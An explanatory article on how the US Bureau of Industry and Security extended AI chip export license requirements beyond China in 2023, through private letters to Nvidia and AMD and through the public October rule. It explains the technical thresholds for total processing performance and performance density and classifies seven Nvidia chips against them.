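# The 2023 extension of US AI chip license requirements to the Middle East and Central Asia

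## US export licensing and the chip controls before 2023

In October 2022 the United States began requiring exporters to get a government license to send advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. During 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and administers these controls, extended the requirement to the Gulf states, Central Asia and a range of other countries. Officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China or be used by Chinese companies. BIS first imposed the requirement through confidential letters to the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD, then through a public rule in October. The law firm Covington (2023) lists Bahrain, Egypt, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries the rule covers.

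### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The neural networks behind modern AI mostly multiply large tables of numbers. An accelerator splits that work among thousands of small processing units, so it finishes much faster than an ordinary processor, which has far fewer. The best-known accelerators descend from graphics processors. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, were the leading models when the controls began.

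To train a large model, developers run thousands of accelerators in one data center for weeks or months, connected by fast links so that the chips can constantly exchange results. A single accelerator therefore has little strategic importance, and a buyer's computing power depends on how many chips it can gather as well as how good each one is.

US export rules reflect this concern with the number of chips. In its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security added a technical measure to stop buyers from getting around the limits by combining a larger number of smaller chips. It also asked industry whether the bureau could exempt accelerators physically unable to work together in large groups. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that could exchange no more than one gigabyte per second with anything outside it.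 Such a product would allow small or medium-sized training runs but not the largest ones.

BIS applied the same reasoning when it defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 quadrillion high-precision operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, a little under half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. The definition excludes computers that work together over the internet across long distances.

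### How a license requirement works

BIS regulates exports of commercial goods, including "dual-use" goods with both civil and military applications, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The main legal basis for the EAR is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each entry on the EAR's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components. Computers that contain the chips fall under 4A090.

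Whether an exporter needs a license for an item on the list depends on where the item is going. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism, and each reason applies to certain destinations. The same chip can need a license for Shanghai but not for Tokyo. Separate controls depend on who will receive a product or how it will be used. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that need special permission to receive American goods, and it has particular rules for products bound for Chinese supercomputers.

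Under a license requirement, an exporter must apply for permission before shipping, and officials may approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. The regulations usually tell officials to start from a presumption of approval or of denial. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS still expected the new requirements for advanced computing products to bring in about 1,600 applications a year. A year later, it reported that the rule as a whole had produced fewer applications than its overall estimate of 1,700. For a seller, a license requirement can have nearly the same effect as a ban, because the shipment cannot go ahead while the application is pending or if it is refused.

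BIS can also grant license exceptions, which let exporters ship without an individual application. In 2022, very few were available for the newly controlled chips. One allowed the repair and replacement of equipment that had reached its owner lawfully.

The rules still apply to a product after it leaves the United States. They cover exports from American territory, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within one foreign country. BIS interprets the last term broadly, so that a company makes a transfer when it sends a controlled machine to an outside repair shop or gives it to someone else to store.

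The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover American-made goods wherever they are. They cover foreign-made goods only if the goods contain more than a set share of controlled American content, or if their makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. The second test matters a great deal for accelerators, because Nvidia designs its chips in California and a contractor in Taiwan manufactures them.

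The controls also apply to trade through third countries. A dealer in Dubai who buys accelerators and sells them to a customer in Shenzhen is reexporting them to China and needs a license from BIS, even if the dealer has never done business in the United States. Anyone who sells such products knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur may also be breaking the law.

Export controls are hard to enforce abroad because American officials need the host government's cooperation to visit foreign buyers and check that goods are where they should be. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release that accompanied the 2022 controls, announced penalties for companies whose host governments blocked these checks. If a government had not allowed a check within 60 days,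 BIS would put the company on a public list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List.

### The October 2022 rule

BIS released its first general controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and they took effect on 21 October. In the preceding months, BIS had imposed what it called "company-specific restrictions", including through letters to Nvidia and AMD. The October rule created the two ECCNs, published technical thresholds for them and replaced the private instructions with a requirement for every exporter.

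BIS justified the rule by citing China's uses of advanced computing. It said the Chinese military was using it to plan operations, manage logistics, and run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming, while weapons designers were using it for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also said Chinese authorities were using AI surveillance tools to track citizens.

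BIS had raised weapons concerns before, in 2015, when it restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had built two of the Tianhe supercomputers with American processors and circuit boards, and BIS believed the machines were used for nuclear weapons work.

BIS applied the controls to all of China rather than only to military buyers because of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. BIS argued that the policy had made it much harder for exporters and the US government to tell which sales would serve only civil purposes.

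Companies and other commenters disputed parts of this case. One pointed to research indicating that Chinese military systems relied mainly on older chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but answered that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used to design other weapons. Much of this reply concerns large computing installations, and therefore access to chips in quantity. Another commenter thought that exporters' own compliance programs made further controls unnecessary. BIS replied that such programs exist to follow the rules as written and cannot replace regulation.

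In the October 2022 rule, BIS applied the regional-stability control on the newly controlled chips and computers to China alone. An older anti-terrorism control also applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, and other parts of the EAR, such as the sanctions on Russia, remained in force. An exporter could ship thousands of accelerators to Dubai or Almaty without a license, provided that the buyer was not on a restricted list and the exporter did not know of a forbidden destination or use.

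The 2022 controls on China also covered Hong Kong, which has the same license requirements as the mainland, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). Macau is a separate destination under the Export Administration Regulations, so BIS had to add it. The requirement for Macau began on 17 January 2023 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, the next day. Goods already on their way could complete the journey without a license until 16 February. Some later summaries blur the start date. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023), for example, describes the 2022 controls as covering China and Macau together.

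In the Macau amendment, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited Macau's status as a Chinese special administrative region and the risk that goods sent there would move on to China. It also mentioned heavy Chinese investment in a zone for developing semiconductors in Macau. Nine months later, BIS gave the same risk of onward movement as its reason for requiring licenses for countries over which China has no sovereignty.

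### Diversion and its two routes

Diversion occurs when a controlled product goes to a destination, user or use that the US government has not authorized. With AI chips, officials worried about physical resale to China and about Chinese companies' use of data centers in other countries.

Resale is the older and simpler problem. A company in a country without a license requirement buys accelerators, and it or a later owner ships them to China, perhaps through several intermediaries. This was already unlawful under the October 2022 rule unless BIS had licensed the shipment to China. The exporter had to weigh the information it received in the normal course of business, but no official had to review the first sale before the chips left. They could have been resold more than once before anyone investigated. A license requirement for the first buyer's country makes officials review the transaction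 while the seller still has the chips.

BIS wrote that it wanted to hinder the diversion of chips through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. It said the concerns behind its 2023 changes came from press and other open reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, but it did not say how many chips had been diverted.

Chinese companies could use data centers abroad to get the computing power without bringing the chips into China. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and were using and operating data centers outside China. Because the 2022 license requirement depended mainly on where the chips were going, a delivery to a Chinese-owned data center in a third country could fall outside it. "Diversion" is therefore an imprecise term for much of this activity,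 which gave chips to users the policy was meant to exclude but often broke no rules.

It was even simpler for a Chinese customer to rent time on a foreign cloud company's accelerators and send the work over the internet, while the hardware stayed with its owner. A commenter on the October 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could shift their computing to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS answered that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond. In October 2023 it asked the public for ideas on regulating cloud providers but, as Covington noted, placed no restrictions on them.

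Both routes involve delivering chips to a third country. If BIS requires a license for that delivery, officials can ask about resale and about the data center's customers in the same review. The requirement gives officials much less control over a cloud company whose chips are already installed, or whose data centers are in a country to which chips can be exported without a license.

### Timeline, August 2022 to November 2023

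- August 2022: BIS tells Nvidia and AMD by letter that they need licenses to sell their most advanced AI chips to China.
- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the October 2022 rule. The chip controls take effect on 21 October.
- 17 January 2023: BIS extends the controls to Macau.
- August 2023: Nvidia discloses that the US government has imposed a further license requirement, which covers certain customers and regions outside China, including some countries in the Middle East.
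- 17 October 2023: BIS announces the October 2023 rule and publishes it on 25 October.
- 17 November 2023: The October 2023 rule's general effective date.

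## License requirements imposed by letter, and what Nvidia disclosed

BIS began to extend the chip controls beyond China about three months before it announced the October 2023 rule. In July 2023 it told Nvidia to get licenses before sending some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions, including some Middle Eastern countries. BIS did not publish the requirement, and outsiders learned of it from a sentence in Nvidia's next quarterly report. BIS had imposed requirements this way in August 2022 for sales to China and Russia, and did so again on 23 October 2023, when it brought part of the new rule into force early for Nvidia.

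### How an "is informed" letter works

Most license requirements appear in the published regulations, but several sections of the Export Administration Regulations also let BIS create a requirement by notifying a company directly. The notice is called an "is informed" letter because it informs the company that it needs a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs a legal basis to impose a license requirement by letter. One legal basis is section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, which allows BIS to require a license for any item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be used by, or diverted to, the armed forces or weapons makers of certain countries. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, named this section as the basis for the August 2022 letter to Nvidia and listed the countries as Belarus,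 Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. Nicaragua has since been added. No Middle Eastern country is on the list, but BIS can still require a license for a shipment to the Gulf if it thinks the goods may be diverted to the Chinese military.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a similar power under section 744.23 of its regulations, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. The section covers supercomputers and chip production in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and also covers diversion. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer identified it as the basis for letters that restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 (*Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*, 2025). Nvidia did not say which section BIS relied on in July 2023.

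Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. The notice may be oral at first, but a signed written notice must follow within two working days. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter sets out which items or activities need a license, how officials will judge applications and how to apply. A recipient that ships without the license faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for any other breach of the regulations. BIS also sends milder letters, such as "red flag" letters warning that a customer may have reexported goods illegally. Those require a company to make further checks but do not by themselves create a license requirement.

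A license requirement imposed by letter takes effect when the exporter is notified. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the chip controls to Macau by a published rule, it gave goods already on their way about a month to arrive. A letter need not include this allowance. For notices under the sections on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons, BIS (2008) stated that an exporter may not proceed even with a shipment in transit.

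An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it, whereas every exporter of goods subject to the regulations must comply when BIS adds a buyer to the Entity List. If BIS writes only to Nvidia, the letter does not require a distributor that already owns H100s to get a license, though the general rules against knowingly supplying a forbidden user or use still apply. But because few companies design advanced accelerators, BIS can reach much of the supply by writing to one or two of them.

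BIS does not have to consult anyone outside government before sending a letter. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from the federal laws that require agencies to publish proposed rules for comment and that let courts review agency action. The exemption covers public rules as well as letters, but BIS did invite comments when it published the October 2023 rule. The act also requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations, but a letter uses a power already in the regulations and does not amend them.

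That leaves disclosure to the company that receives the letter. US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about developments that matter to their business, and a new restriction on a leading product may well qualify. A privately owned chip designer would have no such duty. In April 2025 the public again learned of new chip restrictions from filings by Nvidia and AMD, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported.

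### The letter of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing five days later. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) quoted the filing, and Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduced a longer passage from it.

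The requirement also covered computers containing the chips, the technology needed to support or develop them, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia could still design weaker chips that fell outside the requirement, and it later sold two of them, the A800 and H800, in China.

Officials told Nvidia in 2022 that they were imposing the license requirement because the products might go to a military use or user in China or Russia, but it applied to every customer in both countries. In May 2025, BIS sent letters to three suppliers of chip design software restricting their exports to China as a whole. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) described this as a new use of a tool that had traditionally named specific entities. However,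 Nvidia's 2022 filing shows that BIS had already used a letter to cover whole countries almost three years earlier.

Nvidia also warned that the 2022 letter might delay completion of the H100, because part of the development work depended on sending chips and technology to China. By 1 September the government had authorized the exports needed to continue that work. It also allowed Nvidia to support American A100 customers from China until 1 March 2023 and to fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. When a rule is public, companies can raise such problems in comments that anyone can read, but Nvidia raised them privately after the requirement had taken effect and obtained changes within a week.

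AMD said in September 2022 that new license requirements would halt exports of its MI250 accelerator to China. The October 2022 rule replaced the instructions to AMD and Nvidia about six weeks after the letter to Nvidia.

### The letter of July 2023

Nvidia's quarterly report of 28 August 2023 was the first public disclosure of a license requirement beyond China and Russia. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips* quoted the report, which said the government had told Nvidia of an additional license requirement during the second quarter of its fiscal year. The requirement covered "a subset of A100 and H100 products" bound for "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East".

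The quarter ended on 30 July. Nvidia's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2024), dates the notice more exactly, to July 2023. Nvidia therefore disclosed the notice between four and a little over eight weeks after receiving it, compared with five days in August 2022. The company may have thought the matter less important to investors this time. It said in a separate statement that the requirement did not affect a meaningful part of its revenue and that it was working with the government to address it.

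Some coverage misapplied another of Nvidia's assurances. Nellis and Cherney (2023) wrote in *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia, AMD*, a Reuters report, that Nvidia expected no "immediate material impact" from the new curbs. In the passage that Fox Business quoted, Nvidia used those words about additional restrictions, "if adopted", that the government had not yet imposed. Nvidia's separate statement is better evidence of how it regarded the July requirement.

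Reuters also reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that AMD had received a letter with similar restrictions and that the effect on its revenue was not material. This is weaker evidence than there is for Nvidia's letter, which Nvidia itself reported to its investors.

Nvidia did not name the countries in its disclosure, and its word "including" implies that some of the regions lay outside the Middle East. Central Asia may have been among them, but Nvidia did not mention it. The phrase "certain customers" suggests that BIS singled out particular buyers, though Nvidia did not say who they were or whether they were in the same regions. It also did not say which A100 and H100 products made up the "subset".

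Nvidia gave no reason for the requirement either, and Reuters wrote at the time that the risk posed by exports to the Middle East was not immediately clear. In *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia*, Lin cited a Guardian report that the government wanted to prevent resale to China, where A100s and H100s were turning up on the black market. This explanation is plausible because BIS gave a similar reason for the October 2023 rule. But BIS has not confirmed this explanation for the July letter, and concern about a particular customer could have led to the same requirement.

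### The reports of a ban

Lin's headline described the requirement as a ban. Al-Monitor, a news site that covers the Middle East, wrote that the chips had been added to a "no-export" list for some countries in the region. It then quoted Nvidia's sentence, which mentions only a licensing requirement. Under that requirement, Nvidia could still sell the chips if BIS approved.

On 31 August 2023 the Commerce Department responded that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East". Fox News reported that the department would not comment on whether it had imposed new requirements on specific companies. The department's statement was compatible with Nvidia's disclosure that it needed permission for some sales, although it sounded like a denial. Nellis reported for Reuters that neither Nvidia nor AMD had said whether the government had refused it a license.

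The department also did not say that it had approved any sale. Its statement would have been accurate whether BIS had approved every application, had yet to decide any of them, or had received none. A customer waiting for chips could not infer from it that a license would arrive soon, or at all.

The spokesperson told Fox Business that BIS could neither confirm nor deny any action involving a single company, because a confidentiality law, 50 USC 4820(h), generally prevented it from releasing information about specific licenses and related matters. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* does require the withholding of information that the government obtains through license applications, investigations and other export control operations. It lists applications, licenses and license determinations among the protected material. It does not name "is informed" letters, though its reference to other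 operations is broad.

The same law allows the Secretary of Commerce to release protected information if the secretary determines that this is in the national interest. It also lets the responsible congressional committees obtain the information on request. The law therefore gave BIS a legal basis for withholding the information but did not absolutely prohibit disclosure. BIS had also acknowledged "company-specific restrictions" in general terms when it issued the October 2022 rule.

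### Nvidia's filing of 17 October 2023

On the day BIS announced the October 2023 rule, Nvidia told investors in a filing how it expected the rule to affect its business. The filing was much more specific than its August sentence because the government had now made the requirement public. Nvidia (2023) said the new requirements covered exports to China and to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the US government's lists of countries that raise national security, missile technology or arms embargo concerns. It named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as examples and said Israel was excluded.

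Nvidia gave no reason for choosing these examples. Investors could see from the mention of Vietnam that the rule extended well beyond the Gulf. The exclusion of Israel particularly mattered to Nvidia, which had bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, in 2020.

The July letter from BIS to Nvidia covered a subset of two product lines and some Middle Eastern countries, while the October rule applied to whole groups of countries and to any chip above its thresholds. The October filing does not establish which countries the July letter covered, though Saudi Arabia and the Emirates may well have been among them.

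Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 as covered products. It had designed the A800 and H800 for China under the earlier limits, and the RTX 4090 was a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. Nvidia said the list was incomplete, and its later annual report added the L4. The requirement also covered future products above the thresholds and any system containing a covered chip. Nvidia's examples of such systems were its DGX computers, which it sells as complete machines, and its HGX systems, which other manufacturers build into their own servers.

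Nvidia also reported that the requirement applied to buyers headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and to buyers whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in one. Such a buyer might still need a license for chips delivered to a data center elsewhere.

Nvidia warned in the filing that it might have to move some of its own operations out of "one or more of the identified countries", but did not say which operations or countries. It had given a similar warning in 2022, but only about China. An export rule can have this effect because it applies when a company sends controlled chips to its own laboratory or warehouse abroad, as well as when it sells them.

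Nvidia also warned that it might have trouble supplying customers outside the affected regions. This could happen when a chip for a customer in an unrestricted country passes through a restricted one, as Nvidia's earlier use of Hong Kong to fill orders shows. Nvidia said it might seek licenses for customers but could not assure investors that the government would grant them or act in time. It expected no meaningful effect on its near-term results.

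### The notice of 23 October 2023

Nvidia initially expected to have about 30 days before the new requirements applied. On 23 October, six days after the announcement, the government told the company that the requirements were effective immediately for some of its products. Nvidia disclosed this the next day. For those products, the requirements took effect 25 days before the rule's general effective date, which was unchanged at 17 November.

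Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* reported that the change applied to products that had a total processing performance (the rule's measure of a chip's computing power) of 4,800 or more and were designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. It did not name the L4, L40 or RTX 4090, which it lists elsewhere among the products covered by the rule. BIS had therefore brought the date forward for Nvidia's most powerful data center products and left it unchanged for some others.

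Several reports presented this as a matter of sales to China. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* described controls on shipments to China, and Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* (2023) concluded that Nvidia could no longer ship the five products there. But Nvidia said that the rule's licensing requirements had taken effect for those products, without limiting the statement to China. The rule also covered Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, so Nvidia apparently lost its remaining weeks of license-free sales to those countries too.

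Nvidia gave no reason for the change, and BIS declined to comment. Tom's Hardware pointed out that exporters usually get a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered and sometimes paid for. A month's notice also gives buyers time to order as many chips as they can before the controls begin. The earlier date was most likely meant to prevent such a rush. The law firm Miller & Chevalier similarly suggested in *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) that BIS sent the H20 letters of 2025 because it probably wanted to act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked on a new policy.

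### Speed, secrecy and predictability

The case for acting without warning is strong when buyers can stockpile the product. Accelerators keep working for years, so a customer that receives thousands the day before a control begins can use them long afterward. BIS could also act quickly on 23 October 2023 with little harm to public understanding, because the rule was already public. Nvidia's customers lost time, but they and anyone else could read which countries and products the rule covered.

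The same argument is a weaker justification for the secrecy of the July letter. The law already allowed BIS to issue a public rule without a long consultation, so it did not need a private letter to avoid one. Section 744.21 even lets BIS announce this kind of requirement in a Federal Register notice. A private letter did have practical advantages. BIS could write it for two companies without first settling thresholds and country lists for the whole industry, and it could restrict sales to a suspect customer without publicly accusing anyone. These may be good reasons for a temporary measure, but they do not explain why BIS could not at least name the countries during the three months before the October rule.

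Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), said some recipients considered the letters unfair because BIS did not always write to their competitors. A recipient could lose a sale that a rival was still free to make. The Semiconductor Industry Association had also objected to the 2022 letters, which forced some companies to stop sales before the public rule appeared. If Reuters' source was right about AMD, BIS limited this problem in July 2023 by restricting two direct competitors at about the same time. Outsiders cannot tell whether the terms were the same or whether other suppliers received letters.

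In September 2022, Lowenstein Sandler described the letters as rare. A year later, Fischer said that BIS was increasingly using them to act on new technologies before its own rules did. The instructions can also change quickly. BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, and by 15 July Nvidia had announced the government's assurances that it would approve sales of the chip to China.

Foreign buyers bear much of this uncertainty. In August 2023 a company planning a data center in the Gulf could not look up whether its country was on the list, whether BIS had singled it out as a customer, or which A100 and H100 products it could still order freely. It had to rely on what Nvidia told it. From October it could check its country and the chip's specifications against a published rule, but it still could not rely on the rule's published effective date, which BIS changed for Nvidia within a week.

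## Which chips need a license

Under the October 2023 rule, whether an accelerator needs a license for a covered country depends on its computing power, its computing power per square millimetre of silicon, and whether its maker designed or markets it for data centers. BIS adopted these criteria after Nvidia designed two products to stay within the October 2022 limits.

### The 2022 test, the A800 and the H800

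The original ECCN 3A090 covered only chips that met two thresholds. The first was a computing power of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory. The A100 met both, with a computing power of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

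Nvidia therefore had to lower only one of the two figures. It made the A800 by cutting the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second without reducing its computing power. It made the H800 the same way from the H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes per second. The H800 had more than three times the computing power named in the rule, but Nvidia could ship it to China without a license because its links were below the rule's speed threshold.

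Slower links delay training because chips do no useful work while waiting for data from each other. Developers can compensate by moving less data between chips, or by moving it while the chips are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It dropped the link-speed criterion and kept 4,800 as its main threshold for computing power, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

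### Total processing performance

Commenters had told BIS that there were several ways to calculate computing power under the 2022 text. The 2023 rule replaced the old measure with total processing performance (TPP) and set out the calculation in technical notes:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on a data sheet, which already includes the doubling, by the bit length.

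The bit length is the size of the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this advantage. BIS gives the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, both of which give 4,800. Where the results differ, the exporter must use the highest.

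The notes also define the speed to use as the chip's theoretical peak, even if the chip runs slower in practice. BIS assumes this peak is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Some chips can run faster by skipping zeros in the tables of numbers they multiply, and manufacturers often advertise this higher speed, which on Nvidia's products is up to twice the ordinary one. BIS excludes this gain, so exporters have to use the lower "dense" figure.

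### Performance density

Performance density is the measure that BIS added to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional type used in advanced chips. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding memory or cheap silicon with older, flat transistors.

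If Nvidia divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6, high enough for the rule to treat it like the whole A100. If Nvidia divided the A100 into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, and BIS does not apply 3A090 below a TPP of 1,600 at any density. The density measure therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to replace large chips with small ones, and a buyer who does so has to connect more of them.

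### The two tiers

BIS divided the covered chips into two tiers, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of the tier's two tests.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS described 3A090.a chips as the most powerful data center chips and the greatest concern for national security. It considered 3A090.b chips less powerful, but believed a developer with enough resources could still use them to train large AI systems. The entry covers graphics processors as well as Google-style tensor processors, programmable logic chips and custom chips designed for a single customer, provided that they reach the thresholds.

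The thresholds allow only a narrow range of data center chips to be exported without a license. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 needs no license only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Standard chipmaking equipment prints at most about 860 square millimetres in one exposure. A single-die chip that needs no license is therefore limited in practice to a TPP just under 2,400, and reaching that level takes a die of about 750 square millimetres, close to the largest that can be made.

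### Seven Nvidia chips

The table applies the formulas to seven Nvidia products. The speeds are the dense figures from Nvidia's data sheets, in trillions of operations per second, and the die areas come from its technical papers. For the H20, the speed instead comes from widely reported specifications, and the area is the H100's, assuming both chips use the same die. The H100 listed is the SXM version, the faster of the two main types.

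| Chip | Speed and bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 3A090.a |
| L40S | 733 at 8 bits | 5,864 | 609 | 9.63 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 609 | 8.68 | 3A090.a, but not a data center chip |
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 362 at 8 bits | 2,896 | 609 | 4.76 | 3A090.b |
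| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Below both tiers |
| L4 | 242.5 at 8 bits | 1,940 | 295 | 6.58 | 3A090.a |

The A100 is only 4 percent above the TPP threshold and 2 percent above the density threshold, so BIS evidently set both with this chip in mind. A version about 4 percent slower would fall under 3A090.b, where the rules are much lighter for most countries. The A100 would have to lose more than half its computing power to fall outside both tiers on the same die.

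The density measure was meant to catch small, efficient chips like the L4. The L4 has less computing power than the H20 but belongs in the stricter tier because its power is concentrated in about a third of the silicon area.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its large die keeps its performance density below 3.2. The density calculation includes the whole die, including any parts the manufacturer has switched off, so a company can lower a chip's density by disabling some of its processing units.

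BIS no longer considered link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900-gigabyte-per-second link speed as the H100. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's. Neither feature counts toward TPP, but both help when a model is answering users' questions, because chips doing that work often spend more time fetching data than calculating. The thresholds are therefore a better guide to a chip's value for training models than for running them. When BIS restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025, the terms Nvidia disclosed referred to memory and link speeds instead of TPP.

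Nvidia did not name the L4 or L40 when BIS brought the rule forward on 23 October 2023 because both have a TPP below 4,800, as the table shows.

### Chips not meant for data centers

Gaming graphics cards use much the same technology as accelerators. To avoid controlling more of them as they improved, BIS excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers. An excluded chip also does not make a computer containing it subject to the controls.

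Nvidia uses the same die design for the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, but the exclusion covers only the gaming card. The RTX 4070 Ti is faster, with a TPP of roughly 2,560, and its density is well above 5.92. It still needs no license under 3A090, while the L4 is in the top tier.

This test depends on the maker's intentions and advertising, so gaming cards do not become data center chips under 3A090 even if a buyer fills a data center with them, although separate rules on forbidden users and uses still apply. BIS seems to have considered the line provisional, since it asked the public how to identify more precisely which chips raised no concern about large-scale training.

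A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090, falls within 3A090.a whatever its purpose. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, whose TPP of about 4,710 is just low enough to avoid the control.

### License Exception NAC

BIS also created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for all chips in 3A090.b and for chips in 3A090.a that were not designed or marketed for data centers. Of the seven chips in the table, the L40 and RTX 4090 qualified, while the A100, H100, L40S and L4 did not. BIS explained the exception under the heading "Consumer-Grade ICs [integrated circuits] With AI Capabilities", although the L40 is a data center product.

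For China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, the exporter had to notify BIS before the first shipment under a purchase order. BIS and other agencies had 25 calendar days to review the notification. The exporter received a confirmation number on the twenty-fifth day unless they objected, in which case it could not use the exception.

Exporters to the Gulf states and Central Asia did not have to notify BIS. A seller could ship L40s or RTX 4090s to a company in Dubai or Almaty as soon as it had a written purchase order. The license exception did not cover military users or uses, and it did not override the Entity List or most other restrictions based on who the buyer was. The H20 needed neither a license nor the exception.

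The October rule restricted these buyers less than Nvidia's list of covered products suggests. They needed a license for the chips best suited to training large models, but not for several less capable ones. As under the 2022 controls, no official reviewed the first sale of those lesser chips, although a Gulf dealer who reexported L40s to China had to notify BIS.

### Computers and circuit boards

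Buyers rarely order bare chips, so the rules for complete machines matter as much as the rules for chips. A general-purpose computer or circuit board falls under ECCN 4A090 if it contains at least one chip covered by 3A090. A commenter asked BIS to exempt equipment with only one such chip unless someone was using the single-chip setup to avoid a license. BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the control by installing chips in larger products.

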